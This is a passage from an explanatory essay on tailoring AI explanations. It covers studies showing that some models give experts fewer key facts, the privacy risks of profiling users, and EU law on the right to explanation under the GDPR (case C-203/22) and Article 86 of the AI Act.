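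People who say they are experts can receive less information too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about giving up smoking. Five gave fewer key facts to self-described experts than to novices. The imaginary experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the only cause.

Some tailoring systems, such as Wallis and Shortliffe's, are designed to leave out what an expert already knows. But an expert may have asked to check a basic fact. If describing her job makes the answer less complete, she is better off not mentioning it.

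The researchers tried a prompt that required a minimum of facts in every answer, which narrowed the gap in three of the five models. A similar minimum would suit tailored explanations. Every version of the hospital alert could include the estimate, the main reasons for it and the age of the lactate result, and the software could adapt everything else. Designers can check automatically that each version includes these items, without needing to know which groups a model might treat unfairly.

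### The privacy cost

Tailoring may require information that people would not otherwise share. Personality questionnaires, eye-tracking and workplace messages can all reveal more about a person than the system needs to choose an explanation. Wang and colleagues used profiles with ten attributes, including income, marital status and mental health. Their recommendations for real systems include collecting as little data as possible, telling users when the system is using personal context, and letting them opt out or delete what it has stored.

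Someone who consents to software using a document won't necessarily expect everything the software might infer from it. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a check of profiles that a model had inferred from researchers' papers. One profile said that awkward phrasing suggested "a potential non-native English writing background". No participant in the study saw the comment, but a guess like this could offend a reader if wrong or reveal something private if right.

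A system that identifies which nurses tend to accept wrong advice could give them more warnings, but the same record, even if accurate, could hurt those nurses if a manager used it to decide whom to promote. Hospitals could reduce this risk by keeping such records out of staff appraisals and deleting them once the software has chosen an explanation.

Letting readers choose requires much less data than having the system choose for them. If a nurse clicks "show numbers", the software only has to store that setting. It can delete the setting at the end of her shift, though she would then have to choose again the next day. Her choices become more revealing if the hospital stores every click and uses the history to judge her.

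### What EU law requires

EU law requires some automated decisions to come with an explanation that people can understand, but it does not require tailoring the explanation to each reader's knowledge or personality.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an Austrian dispute, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The court held that the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

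Sending her a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

The explanation therefore has to cover what happened to the individual's data, but its wording does not have to be tailored to her. Official European guidelines on the GDPR interpret "intelligible" as understandable to an average member of the intended audience, and the law requires particular care with information addressed to children. A lender could comply by filling in one plain-language template with each applicant's details.

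Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. It covers people who suffer a significant adverse effect from a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The organisation that made the decision must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a person made the final decision. Like the GDPR right, it belongs to the person affected, not to the nurse or loan officer who receives the system's advice at work.

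Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but the right it grants depends on those definitions, so a delay would make it unclear whether people can use the right before the definitions take effect.
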